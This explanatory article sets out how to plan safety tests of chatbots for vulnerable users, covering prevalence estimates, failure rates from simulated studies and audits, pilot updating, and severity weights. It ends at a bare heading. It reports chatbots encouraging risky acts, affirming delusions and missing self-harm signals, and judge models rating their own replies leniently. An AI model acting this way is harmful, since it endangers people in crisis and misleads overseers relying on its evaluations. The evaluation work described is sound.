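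A vulnerable group could plausibly be more or less common among a chatbot's users than among the public. The cost and stigma of therapy may push people towards chatbots, while a severe illness can leave someone without a working phone. A chatbot's users also live in many countries, and their mix of ages and incomes may differ from the public's. If people in the group talk to the chatbot more than others do, their share of conversations will be higher than their share of users.

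The survey's 23.4% is more than 300 times OpenAI's 0.07%, but both figures could be right. The survey figure covers any mental illness during a year, including mild ones, while OpenAI's covers signs of two kinds of emergency during a week. An evaluator who used the survey figure to estimate how common people in crisis are would give that group far too much weight. The survey figure is more useful as an upper limit for broad groups, such as everyone with a mental health condition.

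Surveys of chatbot use come closer to what an evaluator needs. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, the share of people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for psychological advice rose from 13% in early 2025 to 19% in November, according to TRT Haber's *Araştırma*. An estimate made in early 2025 would have been about a third too low by November. The survey still measures a kind of use, so it counts a student who asks how to calm down before an exam the same as one who is thinking about suicide.

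A survey's results can also be limited by who was asked. Sentio University surveyed 499 American adults with an ongoing mental health condition who had already used language models. EMARKETER reports that 49% of the language-model users who reported a condition used chatbots for mental health support. Applying that figure to everyone with a condition would overstate how many use chatbots this way, because the survey left out people who had never tried a language model.

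Figures on message topics are an even less direct measure of vulnerability. More than 5% of messages to ChatGPT concern healthcare, according to OpenAI figures in The Independent's *Over 40 million using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. That is 500 times the share of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, but many of the people asking about healthcare may be healthy or asking for a relative.

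### Estimating age

Developers have begun to estimate age across their whole user base, but not most other traits that evaluators consider. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people to a teen version of ChatGPT if they state an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The number of accounts moved gives OpenAI a rough count of its teenage users.

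Children who use ChatGPT without logging in, or who give a false age, may be missing from that count. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the public does not know how well OpenAI detects these children. The number of adults wrongly counted as children depends partly on policy. A developer that treats users of uncertain age as minors will protect more children but also miscount more adults.

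These errors matter less than they would for psychosis, because minors are a much larger group. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system detects 90% of them while mistaking 5% of adults for minors. It would place 13.5% of users in the teen version, which is too high but close enough for planning a test. With the same error rates, a classifier for psychosis and mania would flag about 5% of users, more than 70 times the true 0.07%.

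A count of minors also doesn't show how much their use varies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the average teenager uses ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, while fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Those few may be the teenagers an evaluator most wants to test for, and their share of conversation time is larger than their share of accounts.

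### People who disclose nothing

Estimates from conversations count only people whose messages reveal that they belong to the group. A woman who has decided to end her life may ask a chatbot only how to cancel a lease. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate would leave her out because it covers only explicit signs. Kempermann and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they asked which personal facts people would mention in a request for advice.

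People with delusions may not know that there is anything to disclose. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, 95 from users and 90 from other people. In 40.5% of all cases, the person no longer recognised their symptoms as symptoms (a loss of insight). The share was 60% in the reports from others but only 22% in the first-hand ones. Because people chose whether to submit a report, these percentages cannot show how common such cases are among chatbot users. They do suggest that asking people about their own delusions would miss many of the worst cases. A classifier is more likely to find these cases if it looks for the false belief itself instead of talk about illness.

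Counts based on diagnoses also miss people. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of chatbot-linked psychosis cases were first episodes. Most of these patients would have had no psychosis diagnosis to report in a survey a few months earlier. The centre's records miss anyone who never went there. Relatives can't identify everyone either, since about 63% of the young people in RAND's survey had told nobody that they used a chatbot for therapy, according to TRT Haber.

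An evaluator can account for users who don't disclose their risk by dividing the detected share by a guess at the fraction who do. If one in three people planning suicide gave explicit signs, the 0.15% would become 0.45%. The invented figures from earlier were a 5% failure rate and a severity weight of 50 for people in crisis, and a 0.2% failure rate and a weight of 1 for everyone else. With those figures, the correction would make the estimate of total harm 2.3 times as high. The overall failure rate, which ignores severity, would rise only from 0.21% to 0.22%.

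But this calculation assumes that the chatbot fails silent users as often as those who speak openly. It may fail silent users more often because it has less to react to, so the evaluator should treat the two as separate groups in the sample. The evaluator can use the detected share as the prevalence of users who show signs, and make a low and a high estimate for silent users. If both estimates lead to a similar division of the budget, a better estimate is not worth obtaining. Otherwise, the evaluator should ask the developer for a hand-checked sample of conversations before setting the weights.

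## Estimating how often the chatbot fails each group

To divide the test budget before the main test, an evaluator can start with a prior estimate of each group's failure rate and correct it with a pilot, a small first round of conversations. The prior can draw on simulated tests, audits of real conversations or reports of harm, but none of these directly gives the failure rate.

### From scores to failure rates

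SIM-VAIL is a good place to start because it tested every combination of vulnerability, intent and chatbot. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each of the 810 conversations for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked their judge models in several ways. GPT-5.2, from a different developer, gave scores that correlated at 0.91 with Opus's. When the researchers had a chatbot write deliberately harmful and safe replies, a judge model typically gave the harmful reply the higher score in 98% of pairs. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the conversations, and his agreement with Opus was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The 27 outside clinicians agreed with the judge model about as loosely as with each other. They were verified doctors, but only ten named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

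These correlations show that the judge models and the doctors rank replies similarly, but not that they would use the same cutoff between safe and unsafe, which a failure rate depends on.

Weilnhammer and colleagues reported average scores but no failure rates, though one of their follow-up experiments allows a rough estimate. It used 482 conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7, all from the eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a score of at least 7 counts as a failure, at least 67% of those chatbots' 720 conversations failed, compared with two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90. A cut-off of 5 or 9 would give different rates, so an evaluator should fix the cut-off before looking at any results.

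### Diagnosis is a weak guide without intent

Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, followed by those with depression or insecure attachment. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) received the least concerning replies. Across intents, replies were most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, relied on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with a risky action, and least concerning when users wanted reassurance.

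These averages hide exceptions. Chatbots generally did well with users who had OCD, but did worse when those users relied on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with risky actions, which for this group meant making their checking and cleaning rituals more efficient. An evaluator who gave all users with OCD a single low failure rate would test these cases too little.

The published test statistics allow a rough calculation of how much each factor contributed to the differences between scores.

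| Source of the differences | Share |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot | 29% |
| Vulnerability | 15% |
| Intent | 5% |
| Particular pairings of vulnerability and intent | 12% |
| Patterns found only in some chatbots | 10% |
| Chance differences between repeats | 29% |

Vulnerability alone accounts for 15% of the variation. Adding intent and the pairings raises this to 32%, so a prior with one rate per diagnosis misses about half of the variation that the full profile explains.

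Some of the effect of the pairings comes from how the researchers wrote the profiles. In the preprint *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the instructions for an "avoidance" user with depression describe someone who skips therapy and cancels plans, while those for a manic user with the same intent describe someone who questions the need for sleep and medication. These conversations differ even though they share a label, and another team might have written them to be easier or harder.

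The psychologically healthy control users raise a similar problem. The chatbots behaved better towards them, but these users' instructions also kept the topics mild. A control user's risky action might be overspending or quitting a job, while a manic user's might be a large financial bet or extreme working hours without sleep. The gap in scores mixes the effects of the vulnerability and the more dangerous topic. That is acceptable for estimating a group's failure rate, since dangerous topics are part of what makes the group risky. To isolate the vulnerability's effect, an evaluator would have to keep the topic and wording the same, which a matched test of delusional users can do.

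Over a conversation, scores rose more steeply for mania and psychosis than for the other three vulnerabilities. A one-turn test would therefore understate the failure rate more for manic users than for users with OCD, making the two groups look more alike than they are. For the same reason, failure rates from tests of different lengths are not comparable.

Most SIM-VAIL conversations ended before the tenth turn. When Weilnhammer and colleagues later continued 766 of them to ten turns, the average score rose by only 0.23 points, or about 5%. This suggests that stopping early did little harm to the comparison, but it is not evidence about much longer use. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that some people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

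### Priors from other chatbots

The nine chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was ten months old when the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Their developers have since released newer models, and OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, so anyone using SIM-VAIL to plan a test today is taking their prior estimate from a different chatbot.

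One chatbot's overall level of failure is a poor guide to another's. On the ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average at 1.02, GPT-5 had the second lowest at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same developer, so a prior based on a chatbot's predecessor will often be too high. The Grok models were an exception, so an evaluator can't assume that a new version has improved.

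The order of the groups transfers better from one chatbot to another, but not perfectly. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was more concerning with psychosis and mania than with OCD, especially when users wanted glorification or help with risky actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had particular trouble with emotional dependence and glorification, but did comparatively well with risky actions. Both Grok models became much more concerning with manic users; the other chatbots did too, but less so. An evaluator who had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro to concentrate on emotionally dependent users would have tested too few conversations with manic users on Grok.

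In the calculation above, the user's profile accounts for 41% of the variation between scores. About a quarter of that 41% comes from patterns found only in some chatbots, so a prior taken from other chatbots could be right about most of the differences between groups and still be badly wrong about one group.

The choice of judge and simulated user adds further uncertainty. In a separate check, four judge models scored their own replies about 0.9 points lower than other judges did. The conversation scores avoid this bias because their judge, Opus 4.5, was not among the tested chatbots. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the single turns, and it rated its own replies in a ninth of the conversations. This may partly explain why only two of its conversations met the cut-off of 7. When GPT-5 replaced both the simulated user and the judge, Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still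 the lowest of any chatbot.

### Do adversarial users exaggerate failure?

SIM-VAIL's simulated users try to provoke failures, so its results may overstate how often chatbots fail real people. In the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers describe their simulated user as "optimized to keep pressing toward the intent". The University of Oxford, which helped lead the study, warned in its announcement that the findings should not be used to estimate how often concerning interactions happen in ordinary use.

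One SIM-VAIL experiment shows that this pressure matters. It replaced the user message just before a chatbot's first highly concerning reply with a calmer one from the same simulated user, who now pushed less hard for agreement. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower for concern. Some of the failures in SIM-VAIL therefore depended on persistence that a real user in the same state might not show.

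The researchers' main defence is that their simulated users are realistic. The clinicians rated 80% of the user messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a real person would keep pushing in the same direction for eight turns. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental-health test with simulated users, cautions that clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, while people usually write to chatbots much more directly, and that nobody has settled what a simulated conversation should resemble. Simulated users may also repeat stereotypes about the people they represent.

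Two other limitations could make the rates too high or too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not calibrate their profiles to real patients, and they describe the profiles as approximations of clinical presentations. They also tested the chatbots through an API, the interface that programmers use. The safeguards in the consumer apps might prevent some failures, but the apps may also remember earlier conversations, which could make a chatbot more likely to go along with a belief the user has repeated many times.

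Adversarial results can still be useful for comparing groups if the pressure raises every group's failure rate by about the same factor. If pressure made failure ten times as likely, true rates of 1% and 5% would become 10% and 50%, and the second group would still fail five times as often. At high rates, the results understate differences between groups because no rate can exceed 100%. True rates of 4% and 20% would become 40% and at most 100%, so a fivefold difference would shrink to at most two and a half times. Since at least two-thirds of the conversations with eight of the chatbots reached a score of 7, some groups were probably close to this ceiling. An evaluator can check whether the comparison holds by retesting a few groups using simulated users with the same profiles but no instruction to provoke a failure.

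### Failure rates in real conversations

Audits of real conversations avoid the problem of invented users, but the same number of failures can give very different rates depending on what the auditors divide by. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A judge model looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that it flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three in which a user had mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources.

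| Divided by | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations the judge model flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Estimated conversations involving suicide or self-injury | about 200 | about 1.5% |
| Confirmed cases that the safety classifier missed | 80 | 3.8% |

The third row comes closest to a failure rate for the group, but it is also the least certain. It is based on a random sample of 600 conversations, in which clinicians found only six that involved suicide or self-injury. All six users had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, which is correct as a share of all conversations. Among conversations that involve suicide or self-injury, zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

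The audit and the simulated tests also counted different things as failures. On published prompts asking for potentially harmful content about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, Ash's underlying model gave a harmful reply 6.2% of the time. That test ran without Ash's safety classifier, and many of its prompts did not test whether a user in danger received a crisis number. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't measure how much the simulated tests overestimate failures.

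Real users can also be harder to help than simulated ones. One Ash user had agreed on a private code with the chatbot, with symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. Black meant intense thoughts of self-harm. The safety classifier missed later messages in this code, although the chatbot recognised them and gave crisis resources. A language model playing a suicidal user would probably not invent such a code, so a test without real conversations could miss this kind of failure. The audit covered only suicide and self-injury, and only users who had agreed to share their data.

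### Incident reports, lawsuits and complaints

Reports of harm show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because they leave out the conversations in which nothing went wrong. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how often a given use causes harm, which is the failure rate, but also on how much people use the systems and how readily they notice and report harm.

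They illustrate the problem with conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were summaries covering many cases, including a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. The rise was sixfold counting all entries and threefold counting only individuals. Counting every harm that the entries might represent, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Whichever count is right, if the number of conversations in which users sought this support had grown just as fast, the failure rate would not have changed.

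The cases in these databases are also unrepresentative. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the press to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those submitted come from English-language media. The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of how much attention it received, because it often depends on how long one volunteer searched.

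*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident data favours sudden, alarming events that lead to legal action. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. All the incidents came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none of the reports was a child's own account.

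Lawsuits and complaints have similar problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance that uses incident data, notes that the number of lawsuits reflects how the legal market responds to AI as much as the harm itself. Its lawsuit data come mostly from the United States and leave out criminal cases. Several user complaints can describe the same incident, and the number of cases companies find depends partly on how much they spend looking for them.

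These biases can make the group with fewer failures appear to have more. Suppose the press reports one in 100 failures with people in suicidal crisis, but only one in 10,000 failures with people who have OCD. Twelve reports about the first group would represent 1,200 failures, while a single report about the second would represent 10,000. An evaluator can reasonably use a reported incident to reject a prior close to zero, but a lack of reported incidents does not justify a low prior, especially for groups whose harms build up slowly.

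### Updating the prior with a pilot

A pilot replaces some of this guesswork with evidence about the chatbot being tested. To combine the prior with the pilot results, the evaluator can write the prior as a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. Its two numbers work like counts of failures and safe conversations, so Beta(1, 9) expresses about as much knowledge as having seen one failure and nine safe conversations. This prior has an average of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%, but it is deliberately vague, with a 95% probability that the true rate is between 0.3% and 34%.

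If the chatbot fails in 3 of 20 pilot conversations, the evaluator updates the prior by adding 3 to its first number and 17 to its second, which gives Beta(4, 26). The new average is 4 ÷ 30, or about 13%. This is between the prior's 10% and the pilot's 15%, but closer to the pilot's because the pilot has 20 conversations and the prior is equivalent to only 10. The 95% range narrows to between 4% and 27%.

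The sum of the two numbers therefore determines how much new data can change the estimate. This matters most when the prior comes from an older version of the chatbot. Suppose the old version failed 20 of 200 manic users, and the new one fails 6 of 20 in a pilot.

| Use of the old result | Prior | After the pilot | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full strength | Beta(20, 180) | Beta(26, 194) | 12% |
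| As if it were ten conversations | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(7, 23) | 23% |
| Not at all | None | 6 failures in 20 | 30% |

If the old result is given full weight, the higher failure rate in the pilot barely changes the estimate. But if the new version still failed 10% of manic users, a pilot of 20 would contain six or more failures only about 1% of the time, so the old result probably no longer applies. Overall failure rates differ so much between chatbots that it is safer to count a result from another model as only 10 or 20 conversations, however many it came from.

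These calculations assume that the pilot conversations are independent, which is not true if the evaluator repeats the same few profiles. Repeats of one profile tended to turn out alike in SIM-VAIL, where the published statistics suggest a correlation of roughly 0.4 between repeats within one chatbot and one vulnerability. With that correlation, 20 conversations made up of four profiles played five times each give only about as much information as eight independent ones. Twenty different profiles would make a better pilot at almost the same cost.

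A pilot of 20 conversations per group is good at finding groups that the chatbot fails often, but poor at telling low failure rates apart. A chatbot that fails in 1% of its conversations with a group has an 82% chance of having no failures in the pilot, and one that fails in 5% still has a 36% chance. With ten groups, the pilot would use 200 of the 1,200 conversations in the earlier example. The evaluator can count these 200 towards the final results, as long as the profiles, the judge model and the standard for failure stay the same.

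## Weighting groups by how bad a failure would be

A severity weight can change a group's share of the risk more than anything else the evaluator knows about the group. In the invented example of secure adults and people in crisis, the crisis group had 20% of the failures but 93% of the risk, entirely because its failures were given a weight of 50. Evaluators should be able to explain where such a weight came from.

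Kempermann and colleagues define the safety of advice as how safe it is for a particular user "when acted upon", given that user's circumstances. Severity is then the harm that follows if the user does what the reply suggests. This definition suits advice better than flattery or agreement. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he may be worse off even if he does nothing, so for such replies "acting" has to include believing them.

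The harm depends on the user because the same action can harm one person more than another, and some people are more likely to take it. Product-safety authorities in the European Union estimate the likelihood of an accident by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) gives the example of a weak hammer head that breaks (1 in 10), sending a piece at the user (1 in 10) that hits the user's head (1 in 3), specifically an eye (1 in 20). The probability of the eye injury is 1 in 6,000.

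The same method works for a chatbot that encourages someone to put their savings into a doubtful business. The figures here are invented.

| After the chatbot's reply | User who is well | Manic user |
|---|---|---|
| The user acts on it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 |
| Nobody steps in | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| The business fails | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Savings lost, per failure | 1 in 500 | 1 in 16 |

Both users lose the same savings, but the manic user loses them about 31 times as often. If the loss also hurt her twice as much, because she could not earn the money back, the weight would be about 62.

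In this calculation, the failure rate describes the chatbot's reply and the weight describes what happens afterwards. Many published scores mix the two. For example, SIM-VAIL's judge scored how concerning a conversation was, which depends partly on what the reply might lead to. Multiplying such a score by a severity weight would count some of the severity twice.

### How vulnerability changed the scores in *Safe for Whom?*

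Kempermann and colleagues used 48 questions on eight topics, such as paying off debt, losing weight and moving a parent into assisted living. Their judge, OpenAI's o3 model, rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, each out of seven, and combined these ratings into an overall safety score.

Scores fell most for highly vulnerable users, from 5 to 3. For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell from 5 to about 4, while financial advice scored about the same with and without the user's profile. For users of low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose towards 6, so a judge without the profile slightly underrates the advice for people who are doing well.

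The judge's instructions let it take off a point for users with many constraints, which could account for half of the fall in scores among the most vulnerable. They also let it add a point for users with strong resources, which could account for the whole rise among the least vulnerable. They contained no such adjustment for medium vulnerability, so that group's one-point fall in health advice is better evidence that the judge found the answers riskier for these users. This evidence is not conclusive, because the judge decided for itself which users had many constraints and could have included some of medium vulnerability.

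The judge used the same severity scale for every user. Death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin scored 7, and a small financial loss scored 2. The instructions told the judge to assess the likelihood of harm and the safeguards for the particular user. The lower scores for vulnerable users therefore probably reflect a greater chance of harm more than a worse kind, as with the manic user's savings.

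In the second experiment, adding personal facts to the questions raised the score for highly vulnerable users only from 3 to almost 4. The facts users said they would mention largely matched those professionals considered important, with an average of 4.5 of the top five overlapping for health and 3.75 for finance. An evaluator therefore shouldn't drop a group's severity weight just because its members are open about their situation.

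Kempermann and colleagues argue that researchers would have to train clinicians and financial advisers extensively before using them to check the judge's scores. But even a well-checked score could not serve as a weight. The fall from 5 to 3 means that the judge rated the advice worse for highly vulnerable users, but it doesn't measure whether the advice was twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

### Why multiplying severity scores goes wrong

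Scales like this one are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares them to school grades. The numbers are category labels, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. The same five levels, from very low to very high, could be numbered 1 to 5 or 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The top level would be five times the bottom one in the first case and sixteen times in the second, only because the labels changed.

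The choice can reverse the order of two groups. Suppose users who want company at night and users in suicidal crisis are equally common, and an evaluator scores failure rate and severity from 1 to 5, even though the worst harm on the scale is a thousand times as bad as the mildest.

| | Company at night | Suicidal crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 30% (score 5) | 0.5% (score 1) |
| Severity | Mild (score 2) | Possible death (score 5) |
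| Score × score | 10 | 5 |
| Severity weight | 5 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate × weight | 1.5 | 5 |

With real weights, the crisis group is more than three times as risky as the company group, although the scores make the company group look twice as risky.

Engineers have run into this problem with risk matrices, grids that combine likelihood and severity ratings. Krisper retells an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and his co-authors, in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the weekly leak would rank as the greater risk because it would get a higher severity rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

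Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than ranking them at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common.

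A risk matrix can rank a lower-risk group above a higher-risk one. For example, a matrix might rate both failure rate and severity as low below 0.5 and high above it. A group with a failure rate of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 has a risk of 0.16, but gets two low ratings. A group with a failure rate of 0.2 and a severity of 0.6 has a risk of only 0.12, but ranks higher because its severity is rated high.

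Chatbot testing could produce this kind of mixture, because developers work hardest on the most severe failures and may make them the rarest. In SIM-VAIL, however, the simulated users with psychosis and mania, whose harms can be severe, also received the most concerning replies. An evaluator cannot know in advance which pattern a new chatbot will show.

Kempermann and colleagues based their judge on a risk matrix and cite Cox's paper among their sources for the method. They did not multiply the ratings, but their rules have a similar weakness. Either a likelihood of at least 5 or a severity of at least 6 put the overall score at 2 or 3, before any adjustment for safeguards. A near-certain small loss and a negligible chance of death could therefore receive the same score.

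Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends risk matrices. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them, but thinks the discussion they start is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a good reason to use a matrix to discuss which groups belong on the list, but not to divide a budget. The evidence that matrices help people understand risk is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices did not always work better than text. Participants understood matrices better when the labels showed that the steps were unequal.

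*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposes fixing the matrix by building its axes so that each step multiplies the real quantity by a fixed factor. If each step on both axes is tenfold, an evaluator can add the two scores, because adding tenfold steps is the same as multiplying the quantities. A 10% failure rate with a weight of 10 then correctly gets the same total as a 0.1% failure rate with a weight of 1,000. Precision is still poor, since two groups in the same cell could differ almost a hundredfold in risk. Krisper would abandon the matrix and estimate each quantity as a range of real values. Both methods require the evaluator to judge how many times worse one harm is than another.

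### Ratios from product safety

EU product-safety rules are a useful precedent because authorities already compare minor injuries with deaths and consider who is using the product. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines sort consumers into three categories. Very vulnerable consumers are children up to three and people with extensive and complex disabilities. Vulnerable consumers are older children up to 14, people with reduced physical, sensory or mental abilities, and people who lack experience or knowledge. The third category is everyone else.

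An authority writes an accident scenario for a particular kind of consumer and adjusts the severity or probability to fit, instead of applying a multiplier to each category. For example, a small child may notice a hot surface only after about eight seconds, and by then has a burn that an adult would have avoided. The Commission also warns against considering only the most vulnerable consumers, because they may be so unlikely to have the accident that another group faces the greater risk.

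The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) replaced this method in December 2024. The new criteria drop the table of consumers, though the type of user still affects severity. They keep a grid that rates the risk as low, medium, high or serious according to severity and probability. Each level of harm has a lowest probability at which it counts as a medium risk, and comparing these probabilities gives an implied ratio between the harms.

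| Severity level | Lowest probability rated medium | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor, needs first aid at most | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 2. Moderate, recovery within six months | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3. Severe, longer or permanent loss of function | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 4. Fatal, or more than about 10% disability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

A level 4 harm therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a level 1 harm. If one in 200 failures with a person in crisis led to a death, and failures with ordinary users did only minor harm, these ratios would give the crisis group about 50 times the weight of ordinary users.

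An evaluator should use the orders of magnitude rather than the exact figures. Authorities use the grid to decide how to respond to a dangerous product, not to calculate how many cuts are as bad as one death. Using the lowest probabilities rated high, instead of the lowest rated medium, would put the ratio between levels 4 and 1 at 50,000. The jump from level 1 to level 2 is also partly a side effect of a change to the scale. In the 2019 guidelines, the Commission explained that some risk ratings rise by two steps there because it had reduced the number of severity levels from five to four.

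The levels also fit some chatbot harms badly. They are based on how much medical treatment an injury needs and how far the person recovers, which works for self-harm but not for a lost friendship or an emptied bank account. A parallel column for other harms considers only how large and how reversible the effect is. The scale in *Safe for Whom?* covers financial harm, but it puts complete financial ruin on the same level as death, so an evaluator who gave each level one weight would treat the two as equally bad.

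### The tenfold margin for children

American pesticide law offers a simpler precedent. Regulators typically set a safe exposure level by taking a dose that did no harm in animal studies, dividing it by ten for the difference between animals and humans, and dividing by ten again for differences among people. If 100 units did animals no harm, the limit for people would be one unit. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added another tenfold margin for infants and children, which would lower the limit to 0.1 units.

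The extra margin accounts for possible harm to a developing child and for gaps in the data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants a smaller one.

In practice, the EPA has often used a children's safety factor smaller than the default tenfold one. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*, reviewed EPA assessments of 59 pesticides from 2011 to 2019. For pesticides other than organophosphate insecticides, the agency applied an additional factor in 13% of assessments of short-term dietary exposure and 12% of those of long-term exposure, usually because of uncertainty in the data. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns on the issue, but Congress's auditors had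 found something similar, reporting that the EPA applied the default tenfold factor in 22% of its decisions between 1996 and 2012.

The factor can also shrink as evidence accumulates. According to the EPA's *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids*, the agency first reduced the factor for these insecticides from ten to three, then reviewed new studies in 2019. Naidenko reports that the agency decided that year that no additional factor was needed.

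A court can require a regulator to explain why it left out a safety margin for children. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the EPA had unlawfully reduced the tenfold children's factor for the pesticide dichlorvos (Federal Register, 2012). In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Epa*, a federal appeals court vacated part of the EPA's order because the agency had not explained why it omitted that margin from some of its assessments.

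For a chatbot test, this arrangement is more useful than the number ten. An evaluator could give every listed group a weight of ten until evidence supports another figure, and explain each departure in writing. The number ten isn't based on evidence about chatbots, and according to Naidenko, even people's sensitivity to chemicals can vary more than tenfold. A stricter pesticide limit for children doesn't reduce protection for adults, but a test budget is fixed, so a higher weight for one group means fewer conversations with others. If every listed group has a weight of ten, the weights don't help the evaluator divide conversations among them.

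### Asking experts for ratios

Evaluators can get ratios directly from experts by asking how many failures of one kind would be as bad as one failure of another. Asking clinicians to rate severity from 1 to 5 instead produces the ordinal scores that cause the problem. A clinician might say that ten users encouraged to skip a therapy session are as bad as one encouraged to stop medication, and that twenty encouraged to stop medication are as bad as one encouraged towards suicide. Together, these answers imply that one user encouraged towards suicide is as bad as 200 encouraged to skip a therapy session. The evaluator can then ask the clinician to compare those two harms directly. An answer of 5,000 would mean that the clinician's judgments are inconsistent and need discussion.

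Experts will disagree, often by large factors, so an ordinary average is a poor way to combine their answers. If three experts give weights of 10, 50 and 2,000, the average is 687, which mostly reflects the highest answer. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, is 100.

The Commission's 2019 guidelines recommend discussing a product risk in a group of three to five people with different expertise, and describing every step of the scenario so that the group can find where it disagrees. This would help with chatbots too. Two psychiatrists who weight mania very differently may agree about how bad it is to lose one's savings and disagree only about how often a manic user acts on advice, which research could answer. The German workplace-safety institute BAuA, in *Safety Gate*, still describes the process as subjective and recommends careful documentation.

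The guidelines also recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means changing each estimate to see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented example, people in crisis would account for 56% of the risk if their weight were 5 instead of 50, and 99% if it were 500. Since they account for most of the risk at all three weights, the evaluator can put them first without settling the disagreement. The number of conversations they should get still depends on the weight and on the rule for dividing the budget.

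### Whether weights rank people

A group's weight is the average harm that follows when a chatbot fails one of its members. It does not measure what those members are worth, though people may reasonably object that weights of 50 and 1 value one user fifty times as much as another. A death counts the same whether the person was in the crisis group or the ordinary one. If a chatbot's advice ruined a secure adult, that would count as much as ruining the manic user, but it would happen less often.

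This answer holds only if the harm scale treats people equally. If an evaluator measured a death by the years of life lost, a failure that killed a 16-year-old would count several times as much as one that killed a 75-year-old, and the weights would rank people by age after all. Similarly, measuring financial harm in dollars would count the loss of a rich user's spare money as worse than the loss of a poor user's rent. The EU severity levels avoid both problems because they are based on how far the person recovers.

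Some people would weight the same harm more heavily when it happens to a child, because a child cannot judge the risk or choose to accept it. The Commission takes a similar view when it expects the tolerable risk to be much lower for toys than for chainsaws. This view is about responsibility, not a person's worth or the size of the harm, so an evaluator who agrees with it should apply it as a separate factor that readers who disagree can remove.

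### Rare grave harms, common mild ones, and who decides

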